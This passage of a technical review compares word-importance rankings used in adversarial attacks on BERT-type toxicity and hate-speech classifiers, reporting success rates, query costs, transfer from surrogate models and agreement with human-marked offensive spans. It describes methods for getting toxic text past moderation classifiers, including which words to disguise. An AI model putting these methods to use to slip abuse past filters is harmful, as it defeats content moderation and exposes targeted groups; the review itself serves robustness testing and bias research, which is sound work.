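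The gap between the ranked and random attacks may be smaller than it looks. For the ranked attack, the comparison combines the accuracy from attacks on one sentence of each pair with a similarity score that the paper reports elsewhere for attacks on the other sentence, so it is unclear which sentence the other two attacks altered. If they altered the sentence that the similarity score is for, the accuracy for the ranked attack should be 11.9%, and its lead over the random attack shrinks from 12 points to 8.

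Yoo and colleagues also measured success at different query limits. At the smallest limits, the random order and the gradient ranking did better than masking and deletion, which use one query per word before they change anything. Masking and deletion overtook the random order once the limit was high enough to cover those initial queries. An outsider who can make only a few dozen queries on a long comment may therefore do better with a random order than with deletion scores.

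### Rankings against toxicity classifiers

Those tests used reviews, news and sentence pairs. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) compared several rankings on toxicity classifiers. Its attack, ToxicTrap, starts from toxic texts that the classifier has labelled correctly and tries to get them labelled as harmless by replacing words with synonyms or slightly altered spellings.

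One target was a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) that labels Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's data as toxic or not. Another was a BERT model that labels tweets as hateful, offensive or harmless. The table also includes beam search, which does not rank the words in advance. At each step, it tries changing every word, keeps the best few altered texts and continues from each of them.

| Search | Success, Jigsaw | Queries | Words changed | Success, tweets | Queries | Words changed |
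|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 98.7% | 27 | 7.1% | 67.6% | 50 | 24.1% |
| Deletion | 99.2% | 48 | 6.8% | 71.5% | 48 | 19.4% |
| Masking | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |
| Weighted saliency (PWWS) | 99.2% | 407 | 6.7% | 74.7% | 179 | 18.8% |
| Beam search | 99.7% | 659 | 7.0% | 90.1% | 442 | 18.8% |

Success rates on the Jigsaw comments barely differ between rankings, because the attack flips nearly every label whichever ranking it uses. Masking and deletion differ by about three comments out of 5,300. A third classifier, which gives Jigsaw comments several labels at once, showed the same pattern, with success rates between 97.7% and 98.8% for the four rankings. The number of queries differs more. Gradients needed just over half as many as masking, so an attacker with white-box access would use the fewest queries by ranking words with gradients.

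The methods differ more on the tweets. Ranking by gradients did worst and changed the most words. It also lost its efficiency advantage, because the attack had to try substitutes for more words before it succeeded or gave up. Masking and deletion differed by about 15 tweets out of 1,970, too few to prefer one over the other.

The tweet results are harder to interpret because Bespalov and colleagues state that the attack could change at most 10% of the words, yet on average it changed about twice that share. Rounding up could explain this for very short tweets, but probably not for the whole set. The limit may not have applied, and whether it did affects how much the ranking should matter.

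ToxicTrap's comparisons of search methods don't include a random order, so they show which rankings work better but not whether ranking is worthwhile. The nearest substitute is a genetic search, which picks words without importance scores and combines parts of the most successful altered texts. It succeeded on 92.7% of the Jigsaw comments and 80.5% of the tweets, beating all four rankings on the tweets. But it used 846 queries per Jigsaw comment and 1,026 per tweet, far more attempts than a single random order would get.

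The beam search result matters most for judging robustness. The attack that ranked words by masking failed on 28% of the tweets, while beam search, using the same substitutes and constraints, failed on only 10%. A tester who used only masking would therefore count at least 18% of the tweets as robust when they were vulnerable.

This extra success takes more queries on long texts. On the tweets, beam search made nine times as many queries as masking and gained 18 points. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues' widest beam search, which kept eight texts at a time, made 58 times as many and gained 3 points. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked attacks for anything much longer. Many toxic comments are short enough to make beam search practical, particularly if testers run the classifier on their own computers.

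### Words without a usable substitute

An attacker can't exploit an important word that has no acceptable substitute, so an attack can fail even when its ranking is right. A ranking that starts with a less important word may do better because that word has a good synonym. Success rates therefore reflect both the ranking and the available substitutes.

The source of the substitute words often affects an attack's success more than the ranking does. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on the same Yelp reviews, ranking words by masking, their success rate was 33.2% with substitutes from embeddings, 55.3% with WordNet and 92.3% with HowNet. Those rates span 59 points, while the largest gap between masking and a random order was 20 points.

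The ToxicTrap tests on tweets show the same thing. Attacks that ranked words by masking and substituted only synonyms succeeded on 33.7% of the tweets when each word had up to five candidate substitutes, and on 70.0% when it had up to 50. Ranking by deletion or weighted saliency instead changed either figure by less than 1.5 percentage points.

A shortage of substitutes also helps explain why TextFooler succeeds much less often under stricter constraints. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) finds that such constraints leave the attack few substitutes to choose from, and concludes that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. A low success rate under strict constraints is therefore not evidence that the ranking put the wrong words first.

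PWWS ranks words by the effect of masking each one and the effect of its best substitute. With BERT as the target and substitutes from HowNet, attacks on movie reviews succeeded 48.8% of the time when words were ranked randomly, 53.6% when they were ranked by masking alone, and 73.6% with PWWS. Masking therefore added about 5 points, and including the substitutes in the ranking added another 20.

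PWWS made 205 queries per review to achieve this improvement, compared with 58 for masking. A greedy search with no ranking did better still, succeeding on 78.6% of the reviews with 214 queries per review. At each step, it tried every substitute for every word and took the best. Yoo and colleagues therefore question whether PWWS is useful, since it needs too many queries to compete with masking and usually succeeds less often than the full greedy search.

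More substitutes don't always make a better test, because some of them remove the toxicity. In one tweet, replacing an insult with BERT's substitute "child" made the classifier label the tweet harmless. ToxicTrap counts this as a success, although the new label may be right. A ranking that puts insults first will produce more of these false successes than one that puts harmless words first, so the test can exaggerate how useful that ranking is.

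Testers can partly separate the two effects by recording which words had at least one acceptable substitute, then comparing the rankings on those words alone. They should also check what the program does with words that had none. In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for ranked attacks, the search ends at the first such word. An attack programmed that way would fail whenever a word with no acceptable substitute ranked first, even if replacing the second word could flip the label.

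### Borrowing a ranking from another classifier

An attacker who can't query the target may rank the words with a surrogate classifier and hope the target relies on the same ones. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tested this in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* on a set of tweets that included 240 offensive ones. They changed words until the surrogate was fooled, then gave the altered tweets to other classifiers.

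The greedy method selected words by their deletion scores from the surrogate, and a second method selected them by attention weights from a separate LSTM. Both methods took replacements from the 20 words nearest to the original in a set of embeddings.

The table shows the share of offensive tweets each target caught before the attack, and how many percentage points that share fell on average across the surrogates. For these tests, Rusert and colleagues adapted the embeddings using deleted tweets that the classifiers they checked had not flagged. NULI and vradivchev are BERT classifiers from a 2019 competition, and MIDAS combines three older kinds of neural network.

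| Target | Caught before attack | Fall with deletion | Fall with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 61% | 26 | 17 |
| vradivchev | 69% | 37 | 35 |
| MIDAS | 66% | 29 | 19 |
| Perspective | 68% | 27 | 16 |
| Offensive lexicon | 54% | 16 | 15 |

Deletion did clearly better against three of the targets, but the reason is uncertain. The deletion scores came from the same surrogate that the attack was run against, while the attention weights came from a different model, an LSTM. Attention may have lost because it is a poorer measure of importance or because the LSTM relied on different words than the surrogate did. Using attention weights from the surrogate would have separated these explanations. The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of score. With deletion, using NULI as the surrogate lowered the other classifiers' results by an average of 32 points, compared with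 21 for MIDAS.

The two methods differed by 2 points against vradivchev, or about five tweets. Rusert and colleagues say vradivchev is generally weak because it removes common words such as "the" before classification, which deprives it of context. Removing these words may also explain why the ranking made so little difference, since a short tweet has few other words to choose from.

The lexicon flags any text that contains at least one listed word. After the deletion attack, it still flagged about 70% of the offensive tweets it had flagged before, so most of those tweets contained a listed word even after the attack had fooled a neural classifier.

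The experiment measures the transfer of whole altered texts, which is a harder test than the transfer of a ranking. The attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy to nearly zero, but much of that effect disappeared on other classifiers. Part of the loss may come from substitutes that worked only on the surrogate, and part from stopping as soon as the surrogate misclassified the text. To test the ranking alone, an attacker would rank the words using the surrogate but try the substitutes on the target.

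Jin and colleagues' results suggest that transfer depends partly on the length of the text. An LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the long, altered movie reviews that had fooled BERT, only slightly below its 89.8% on unaltered reviews. On the much shorter SNLI sentences, two other models correctly classified only 54.6% and 58.2% of the altered texts. The strong transfer between offensive-language classifiers could therefore be due to the shortness of tweets as well as a shared reliance on insults.

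Some of the changes also weakened the message. Crowd workers compared 50 altered tweets from a second dataset with the originals and judged that 31 kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and two lost it.

The Perspective figures apply to the version running at the time of the study. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026, so only existing users can repeat the test before the service closes.

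### Recent tests and large language models

In recent experiments, choosing words by importance still helps, though how much varies with the attack. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports an attack on classifiers that detect AI-written text. Choosing tokens at random instead of by importance, with the attack's other steps unchanged, lowered its success rate by 20.8 points. This is close to the largest gap in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, although the task doesn't involve detecting insults.

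The effect was smaller for PivotAttack, which lost only 3 to 5 points against an LSTM when Liang and colleagues chose its first group of words at random. Randomly ordering the remaining words made hardly any difference. With 100 queries per text, most of the benefit came from the first few words.

There is less evidence for large language models. Liang and colleagues tested random words only on the LSTM. On Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, they compared PivotAttack with seven complete attacks that also differed in how they searched and chose substitutes, so the results don't isolate the effect of the ranking. Chen and colleagues' comparison of attacks on Qwen2.5 has the same limitation.

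The gaps measured on BERT may therefore not apply to a toxicity classifier that is a large language model. Anyone testing such a classifier should include a random word order, and preferably several, since a single one may happen to put the decisive words first.

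## Do the top-ranked words match what people mark as offensive?

A ranking can help an attack succeed whether or not it puts insults first. TextBugger offers the best-known support for assuming that the top-ranked words in toxic text are the offensive ones. Li and colleagues used it to attack a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments, then drew a word cloud of the words the attack had identified as important, with the most frequent ones in the largest type. They observed that these "are indeed toxic words" and gave swear words as examples.

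### What a word cloud can show

The cloud pools words from many comments, so it shows which words the attack most often ranked as important, but not which word ranked first in any one comment. Suppose "idiot" ranks first in 150 of 1,000 comments, and each of the other 850 has a different harmless word ranked first. "Idiot" would dominate the cloud and the harmless words would be too small to read, even though the top-ranked word was harmless in 85% of the comments.

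Abusive posts often use the same few words. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and asked people to highlight the words behind their labels. The three content words that people highlighted most in offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts. A word cloud drawn from such data will therefore show a few insults in large type even if the ranking often puts another word first.

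Li and colleagues also don't say how highly a word had to rank to appear in the word cloud, and the cloud can't show insults that the ranking missed. One of their examples doesn't fit the pattern. An LSTM gave an intrusive question about someone's love life a 96.7% probability of being toxic. Changing only the word "sexual", which isn't an insult, switched the label to non-toxic.

There is better evidence that the chosen words influenced the classifier. With white-box access to the convolutional network, TextBugger succeeded on 82.5% of the comments by changing about 11% of the words, while changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on 0.5%. But a harmless word can also influence a classifier, so these results don't show whether the chosen words were offensive.

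### Measuring agreement with people

A direct test compares the words a method selects with the words people marked in the same text. Precision is the share of the selected words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the method selected. Token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example, "those people are stupid idiots", a reader might mark "stupid" and "idiots", while a method ranks "idiots" first, "people" second and "stupid" third. Precision is then 1 for the top word, 0.5 for the top two and 0.67 for the top three. Recall is 0.5 for the top two words and 1 for the top three, so F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

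Other measures compare spans, or stretches of text. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words two spans share, divided by the number of words that either covers. "Idiots" alone covers one of the two words in the marked span "stupid idiots", so its IOU is 0.5. Mathew and colleagues count a match only when the IOU is above 0.5, so the top two words contain no match and the IOU F1 is 0. Adding the third word produces an exact match but leaves "people" as a wrong span, so the IOU F1 rises to 0.67.

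Many studies of toxic spans count characters instead. The top two words have 12 characters, the marked span has 13 including the space, and six characters are in both, which gives an F1 of 0.48. The same two words score 0, 0.48 or 0.5 depending on the measure, so F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare.

### Measuring agreement with the classifier

All these measures test plausibility, or agreement with people. Faithfulness, or agreement with how the classifier reached its answer, needs measures that use the classifier's output. Mathew and colleagues use two, both from an earlier benchmark called ERASER. If r is the set of selected words and F_y is the probability of the predicted label, then

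comprehensiveness = F_y(X) − F_y(X∖r)

sufficiency = F_y(X) − F_y(r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good. The table gives the results for four selections from the toy text.

| Selected words | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
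| stupid, idiots | 1 | 0.684 | 0.072 |
| people, stupid, idiots | 0.8 | 0.833 | 0 |
| people, idiots | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0 |
| people | 0 | 0.072 | 0.684 |

The three-word selection does best on both measures of faithfulness, although the reader didn't mark "people". This is the right result because the toy classifier counts "people" toward toxicity. The selection "people, idiots" has perfect sufficiency but low comprehensiveness, because either insult alone is enough for the full 4 points.

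### HateXplain's scores

In HateXplain, three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them called it hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 words per post, while posts in the whole collection average 23 words.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers and selected the five words in each post with the highest attention weights or LIME scores. They also trained versions that learned from the highlighted words as well as the labels. The table shows some of the results.

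| Classifier | Score | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | Attention | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
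| BERT, trained on highlights | LIME | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Five words picked at random from a post of average length would have a token F1 of about 0.22. BERT's scores are more than twice that, but still low for identifying the offensive words. Some of the shortfall comes from always selecting five words. If people highlighted only two words in a post, even a perfect ranking would get an F1 of 0.57, because three of its top five words would have to be wrong.

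The IOU scores are much lower because people tend to highlight phrases, while the top-ranked words are often scattered. BERT scores higher than the recurrent network on token F1 but lower on IOU F1, so which classifier does better depends on the measure.

The last two rows show that agreement with people is not a reliable test of faithfulness. Training the recurrent network on the highlights raised its token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got worse. For BERT with LIME, token F1 fell slightly while comprehensiveness rose from 0.436 to 0.500.

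Mathew and colleagues used lists of abusive words to find posts, so explicit insults are probably more common in HateXplain than in toxic text generally, which should make agreement with the highlights easier. People also highlighted words that aren't insults. For example, "white" was one of the three most common highlighted words in offensive posts. A method can therefore agree perfectly with the highlights and still select words that aren't offensive by themselves.

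### Word lists, importance scores and trained models side by side

The most useful direct comparison is in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses HateXplain and a set of toxic comments in which people had marked the toxic spans for a 2021 competition. Those comments came from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites.

They trained BERT to classify whole texts as toxic or non-toxic, scored the words with four methods, and selected the words that scored above a cutoff. They compared these selections with offensive lexicons and with a second BERT model trained on the marked spans. The table gives character-level F1 on toxic texts. "Same" means the training data and cutoff came from the collection named in the heading, and "other" means they came from the other collection.

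| Method | HateXplain, same | HateXplain, other | Civil Comments, same | Civil Comments, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.441 | 0.390 | 0.536 | 0.332 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.540 | 0.342 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.273 | 0.272 | 0.337 | 0.175 |
| LIME | 0.406 | 0.235 | 0.459 | 0.176 |
| Ready-made lexicon, short version | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| Ready-made lexicon, long version | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
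| Lexicon built from marked spans | 0.647 | 0.246 | 0.598 | 0.136 |
| BERT trained on marked spans | 0.749 | 0.427 | 0.644 | 0.257 |

With data from the same collection, integrated gradients agreed with people better than either version of the ready-made lexicon. People had marked about 70% of the text it selected in HateXplain posts and about 60% in Civil Comments. This is the best evidence here for the common assumption, but the result was helped by cutoffs that Schouten and colleagues chose using marked spans. An attacker or tester with only toxicity labels couldn't choose cutoffs that way.

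On data from the other collection, the best lexicon beat every importance score and also the BERT model trained on spans, even though its crude matching rule found "lame" inside "blame". If the aim is only to find offensive words on an unfamiliar site, a word list is the better choice, and it needs no classifier.

The choice of importance score mattered a great deal on HateXplain, where DeepLIFT's F1 was about half that of integrated gradients. The scores also ranked differently than in Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words, where the gradient norm did far better than integrated gradients on BERT. The two tests used different tasks and perhaps different ways of reducing a gradient to one number. Still, the score that best finds the words BERT relies on may not be the one that best matches the words people mark as offensive.

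Schouten and colleagues also examined 75 errors per method on each collection, again using the other collection for training. The importance scores missed an explicitly toxic word in about 37% of their errors on each collection. The lexicon missed one in 20% of its errors on HateXplain and 2% on Civil Comments.

The cutoff may be part of the reason. In 1,209 of its 1,710 errors on Civil Comments, integrated gradients selected no words. That many empty selections is consistent with a stricter setting that the researchers also tuned on harmless texts, but not with the 61% recall behind the table's figure. An attack takes the top-ranked word however low its score, so some of those rankings may still have had an insult at the top.

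### Tests in other languages

In *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction*, Ravikiran and Chakravarthi (2022) tested LIME and integrated gradients on YouTube comments that mix Tamil and English. They trained three BERT-type classifiers on whole-comment labels, then compared the words the two methods selected with offensive spans people had marked in 876 other comments.

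The character-level F1 was 0.23 to 0.26 for LIME and 0.37 to 0.45 for integrated gradients. Marking half of the characters at random scored 0.398. LIME did much worse than this, even with 5,000 masked copies of each comment, and integrated gradients did at best 5 points better. The random score is high because people marked a lot of the text, roughly a third of the characters judging by the F1 of 0.398.

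These results may understate how well the rankings identify offensive words. Ravikiran and Chakravarthi kept every word that scored at least −0.01, which would include words with no effect on the classifier, so they tested that cutoff more than the top-ranked words. LIME did about as well as integrated gradients on comments under 30 characters but worse on longer ones.

They also retrained the classifiers on about 110,000 comments, most of them made by inserting offensive words into harmless comments. The best F1 for integrated gradients rose to 0.502, and adding labels for the position of the insults raised LIME's best F1 to 0.474. (The paper's abstract swaps these two results.) But the inserted words came from spans that people had marked as offensive, so the training data in effect included a list of the words to be found.

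*MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) reports a token F1 of 0.538 on Urdu text for a model that learned to select words using only whole-text labels. One part of the model picks words and another predicts toxicity from only those words, with a penalty for picking too many. Selecting words by attention scored 0.527, and a model trained on marked spans scored 0.600.

The gap between learning with and without marked spans is small, but 28% of the words in the data are toxic, so marking every word would already score about 0.44. The model that scored 0.538 was also trained to classify from a short selection of words. An ordinary target classifier has had no such training, so its rankings could match people's marks less well.

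Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *ToxiTrace* on 2,533 Chinese texts in which people had marked the toxic spans. They trained the RoBERTa model only to tell toxic text from harmless text. The character-level F1 was 0.332 for attention, 0.479 for LIME and 0.499 for integrated gradients. LIME found 82% of the marked text, but only 34% of what it selected was marked. For integrated gradients, those figures were 37% and 76%.

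One method scored each character by multiplying its embedding by its gradient. It reached 0.430 when the researchers selected the top 15% of characters and 0.552 when they used the same scores to look for continuous stretches instead. The 12-point gain therefore came entirely from changing how they selected characters.

Li, Shou and colleagues then trained the model to have larger gradients on toxic spans. A large language model had marked these spans, using the classifier's own scores as hints. Agreement with people's marks rose to 0.776. Masking the selected spans also lowered the toxicity probability more than it had before this training, while masking the same number of random characters raised it slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. So the training changed what the model relied on as well as improving agreement. How well the top-ranked words match people's marks depends on how the classifier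 was trained as well as on the importance score.

### Asking people which words they would hide

Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, gave three graduates a task closer to an attacker's. For each of 100 hateful tweets, the graduates chose, in order of priority, three words they would disguise to get the tweet past an automatic filter. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

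The researchers turned the choices into a scored list, in which a word gained 0.5 each time someone ranked it first, 0.33 for second and 0.17 for third. They built a white-box list from the words that contributed most to an LSTM's hate labels, and a fixed lexicon from existing lists of hateful words. They then altered one word per tweet, using 12 kinds of spelling change and 12 classifiers.

Altering a word from the people's list lowered the classifiers' F1 for hateful tweets by an average of 13% on the collection that the 100 tweets came from. Altering a word from the white-box list lowered F1 by the same amount, and altering one from the fixed lexicon lowered it by 11%. Altering a random noun, verb, adjective or adverb lowered it by 5%. Altering every word of more than three letters lowered it by 16%, so altering one well-chosen word had most of the same effect.

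This shows that people can guess which words matter to a classifier, at least for this kind of tweet. They may not have chosen the same words as the white-box method, because perturbing different words can harm a classifier equally. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.421, which Aggarwal and Zesch call moderate. The white-box list also came from a single LSTM, so most of the classifiers were attacked using another model's ranking. A list made for each classifier might have worked better than the one people made.

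People would sometimes hide words they don't find offensive. In the instructions' example, "Researchers should be banished from holy places", the first choice was "banished", the second "researchers" and the third "holy", none of which is an insult.

There are no results on other data for the words people marked as offensive, but there are for the fixed lexicon. On another set of tweets with fewer swear words, perturbing the lexicon's words lowered F1 by only 1%, while perturbing the words on the white-box list lowered it by 13%. The classifiers therefore relied on words in those tweets that the lexicon didn't contain.

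### How far people agree with one another

All these comparisons treat people's marks as the right answer, but people often mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 on HateXplain's highlighted words, measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The agreement was 0.62 between two experts who marked Portuguese comments about politicians.

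It is possible to convert α roughly into the F1 that one person would get when compared with another. If both mark the same share s of the words, then

F1 ≈ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − s)

In HateXplain, s is about 0.23, so the F1 between two people is about 0.61. BERT's attention scores 0.497, which is much closer to that figure than to a perfect score of 1.

This is not a strict upper limit, because most studies combine several people's marks, which evens out individual habits. The BERT model that Schouten and colleagues trained on marked spans reached 0.749 on HateXplain. How researchers combine the marks also affects the result. Suppose one reader of the toy text marks "stupid" and "idiots", a second marks those two words and "people", and a third marks only "idiots". A majority vote keeps the two insults, so a method that selects "people" and "idiots" has an F1 of 0.5. If the researchers instead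 keep every word that anyone marked, the same selection scores 0.8.

Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in people's marks. Schouten and colleagues found the marks doubtful in 41% of the errors they examined on HateXplain and 24% on Civil Comments.

In the Civil Comments test data, 20% of the toxic comments have no marked span, either because people marked different words or because they thought no particular words were responsible. An importance ranking still puts some word first in those comments, even though there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

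### How reliable the match is

The figures suggest that the top-ranked word is often the offensive one, but a tester could assume this without checking only if the two matched in nearly every comment, which the figures don't support. Even with a cutoff tuned on marked spans, people hadn't marked 30% to 40% of the text that integrated gradients selected. If each of the top three words independently had a 70% chance of being marked, all three would be marked in only 34% of comments.

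The top-ranked word may match what people marked better than that, since a ranking should be most accurate at the top. These studies score whole selections of words, so they don't report how often people had marked the word an attack would change first, which is the most important figure for the attack.

They also don't test deletion or masking scores, which many attacks use. LIME is the closest method, but it handles interchangeable insults better, so deletion scores could agree less with human marks in comments that contain several insults. Measuring this agreement would take only a set of marked comments and one query per word, with a random order and a lexicon for comparison.

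## When the top-ranked word is not the offensive one

If a harmless word ranks first in a toxic comment, either the importance score is wrong or the classifier really relies on that word. A tester should find out which, because a better importance score won't fix a classifier that relies on harmless words. Both problems can affect the same word. In the toy classifier, "people" ranks first by deletion because deleting either insult leaves the other, which keeps the toxicity score high. That is a flaw in the importance score, but the classifier is also at fault because it counts "people" toward toxicity.

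### Testing what the classifier relies on

Necessity and sufficiency give testers a way to check. Balkır and colleagues define both as probabilities over texts similar to the original. For a word w and the label toxic,

necessity = P(label becomes non-toxic when something else replaces w, given that it was toxic)

sufficiency = P(label becomes toxic when w replaces something else, given that it was non-toxic)

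They estimate the two values as follows.

1. They mask many random groups of words in the text. The groups include w when they are estimating its necessity and leave it out when they are estimating its sufficiency.
2. A language model fills each gap with a phrase of one to seven tokens.
3. The classifier labels the resulting texts.
4. Necessity is the average change in the label when w is among the replaced words. A text with k replaced words gets a weight proportional to 1/k, so small changes count most.
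5. Sufficiency compares the average label when w stays with a baseline. In a text of n words, the weight is 1/(n − k), so texts that keep little besides w count most.

The researchers trained the language model only on harmless texts, 130,430 in total. A model that had also learned from abuse might fill the gaps around a group's name with more abuse, and the classifier would then react to that abuse instead of the name. The method requires many queries. For 120 short test sentences, the researchers generated 66,120 altered versions, or about 550 queries per sentence.

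In the toy text, "stupid" is sufficient for the toxic label but not necessary. Among harmless words it gives a logit of 2, so the label is toxic, but replacing it changes nothing while "idiots" remains. The words "goldfish" and "brains" are each necessary for the toxic label, but neither is sufficient.

A deletion score is close to a necessity estimate that changes only one word at a time, so it misses both insults. Changing random groups of words works better because some groups contain both insults. If every group is equally likely, each insult in the toy text has a necessity of 0.40 and each remaining word has a necessity of 0.17.

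### Group names

People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures this bias with template sentences that differ only in the group they name, and reduces it by adding harmless comments that name those groups to the training data. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), recommends measures that don't depend on a threshold, because the choice of threshold can change the results drastically.

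In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia comments. The model still gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic, although the comment objects to disrespect.

The same paper reports that inserting a single word into non-toxic comments raised the probability of the toxic label by 41% on average. The increase is in percentage points, because the formula subtracts the old probability from the new one, so a comment that started at 5% would end at about 46%. The ten words used to calculate this average are swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", and none of them names a group.

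Ebert and colleagues found these words by computing the gradient norm for every word in the toxic training comments, keeping the top five words in each comment and averaging over all the comments. They compared them with the ten words with the highest PMI and with 13 group names from Dixon and colleagues. They inserted the words from each list into 10,000 non-toxic comments and masked them in toxic ones.

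| Word list | Rise in probability when inserted | Fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Group names | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Highest PMI | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Highest average gradient | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Inserting a word roughly tests whether it is sufficient for a toxic prediction, and masking it roughly tests whether it is necessary, though both tests use probabilities instead of labels. By both tests, this classifier relies on insults far more than on group names, which supports the common assumption that the top-ranked words are the offensive ones. But an average over many comments, like a word cloud, doesn't show which word ranks first in a particular comment. The small figure for group names also covers terms as different as "heterosexual" and "muslim", and the effects varied widely by term.

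Balkır and colleagues found much stronger reliance on one group name. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets to detect either hate speech or abuse in general, and tested them on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to expose particular weaknesses. They measured necessity, sufficiency and SHAP scores for the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences. They also counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups. The table gives the results for "Muslims" and names each classifier after the first author of its dataset.

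| Classifier | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The second and fourth classifiers have almost the same SHAP score, but one flags 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Unlike a single importance score, sufficiency distinguishes the two. LIME did even worse, giving "Muslims" a score of about zero on the third classifier. For "women", sufficiency was lower on five of the six classifiers, and the first three flagged only 2% of the harmless sentences.

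One test sentence says that members of a group "disgust me so much". For the first classifier in the table, "disgust" has a necessity of 0.96 when the group is women but 0.2 when it is Muslims. In the sentence about Muslims, the group's name scores 1 for both necessity and sufficiency. A ranking that put the name first would accurately reflect a flaw in the classifier.

High necessity of a group's name is not alone a fault in a hate speech classifier, since hate speech by definition targets a group. Low necessity can even be a warning sign. The Founta classifier for abuse had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of the hostile sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". A general toxicity classifier, however, should rarely depend on a group's name, because an insult can be toxic whoever it is aimed at.

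Swapping the group's name for another group's and comparing the scores takes less work. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did this with five commercial moderation services, using 25,738 pairs of sentences based on the earlier templates and 9,190 based on real posts. Most names of minority groups scored higher than the name of the corresponding majority group, with an especially large gap for "gay". OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall, while words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white".

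The gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, where the other words had already pushed the score towards its maximum. Attackers rank the words in toxic texts, so results from harmless sentences probably overstate how often a group's name would rank first in an attack.

Some evidence on group names is weaker because it only counts words. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), "gay" appears in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. This may just be because abusive texts mention the word more often. When one of the researchers read 50 flagged texts, 32% seemed to be false alarms, 34% were unclear and 34% were toxic.

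### Newer detectors and machine-written text

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at which words influence three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, an open model based on RoBERTa. Six large language models wrote the texts, which were about 34 identity groups. The researchers scored the words in 1,000 texts with the PWWS formula and listed the most influential ones, leaving out any that appeared fewer than 20 times.

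"Gay" came first for all three detectors. For each detector, at least six of the top 15 words name groups, including "lesbian", "whites" and "asians". Most of the others are mildly derogatory, such as "inferior", "weak" and "burden", and a few are ordinary, such as "lack" and "sure". The lists contain no swear words.

The way Shen and colleagues chose the texts and words partly explains this result, so it is weaker evidence against the assumption that insults rank first than it looks. They asked the language models to write about identity groups, so group names were bound to be common. With 1,000 texts spread evenly over 34 groups, each group would have about 29 texts, enough for its name to meet the 20-occurrence minimum. A rare insult would be excluded, however much it influenced the detector.

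The lists also combine hateful and harmless texts. If "gay" matters mainly in the hateful texts, the detectors may be using it correctly to recognise a target, but if it matters as much in the harmless ones, they are biased. Separate lists for the two kinds of text would help to show which is true, and a swap test on the harmless texts would confirm it.

### Hostility without an offensive word

"People like that always need things explained twice" insults a group without using an offensive word, and "I know where you park" can be a threat. Any word that ranks first in these sentences is harmless by itself, so it won't match a list of insults even if the importance score and the classifier are perfect.

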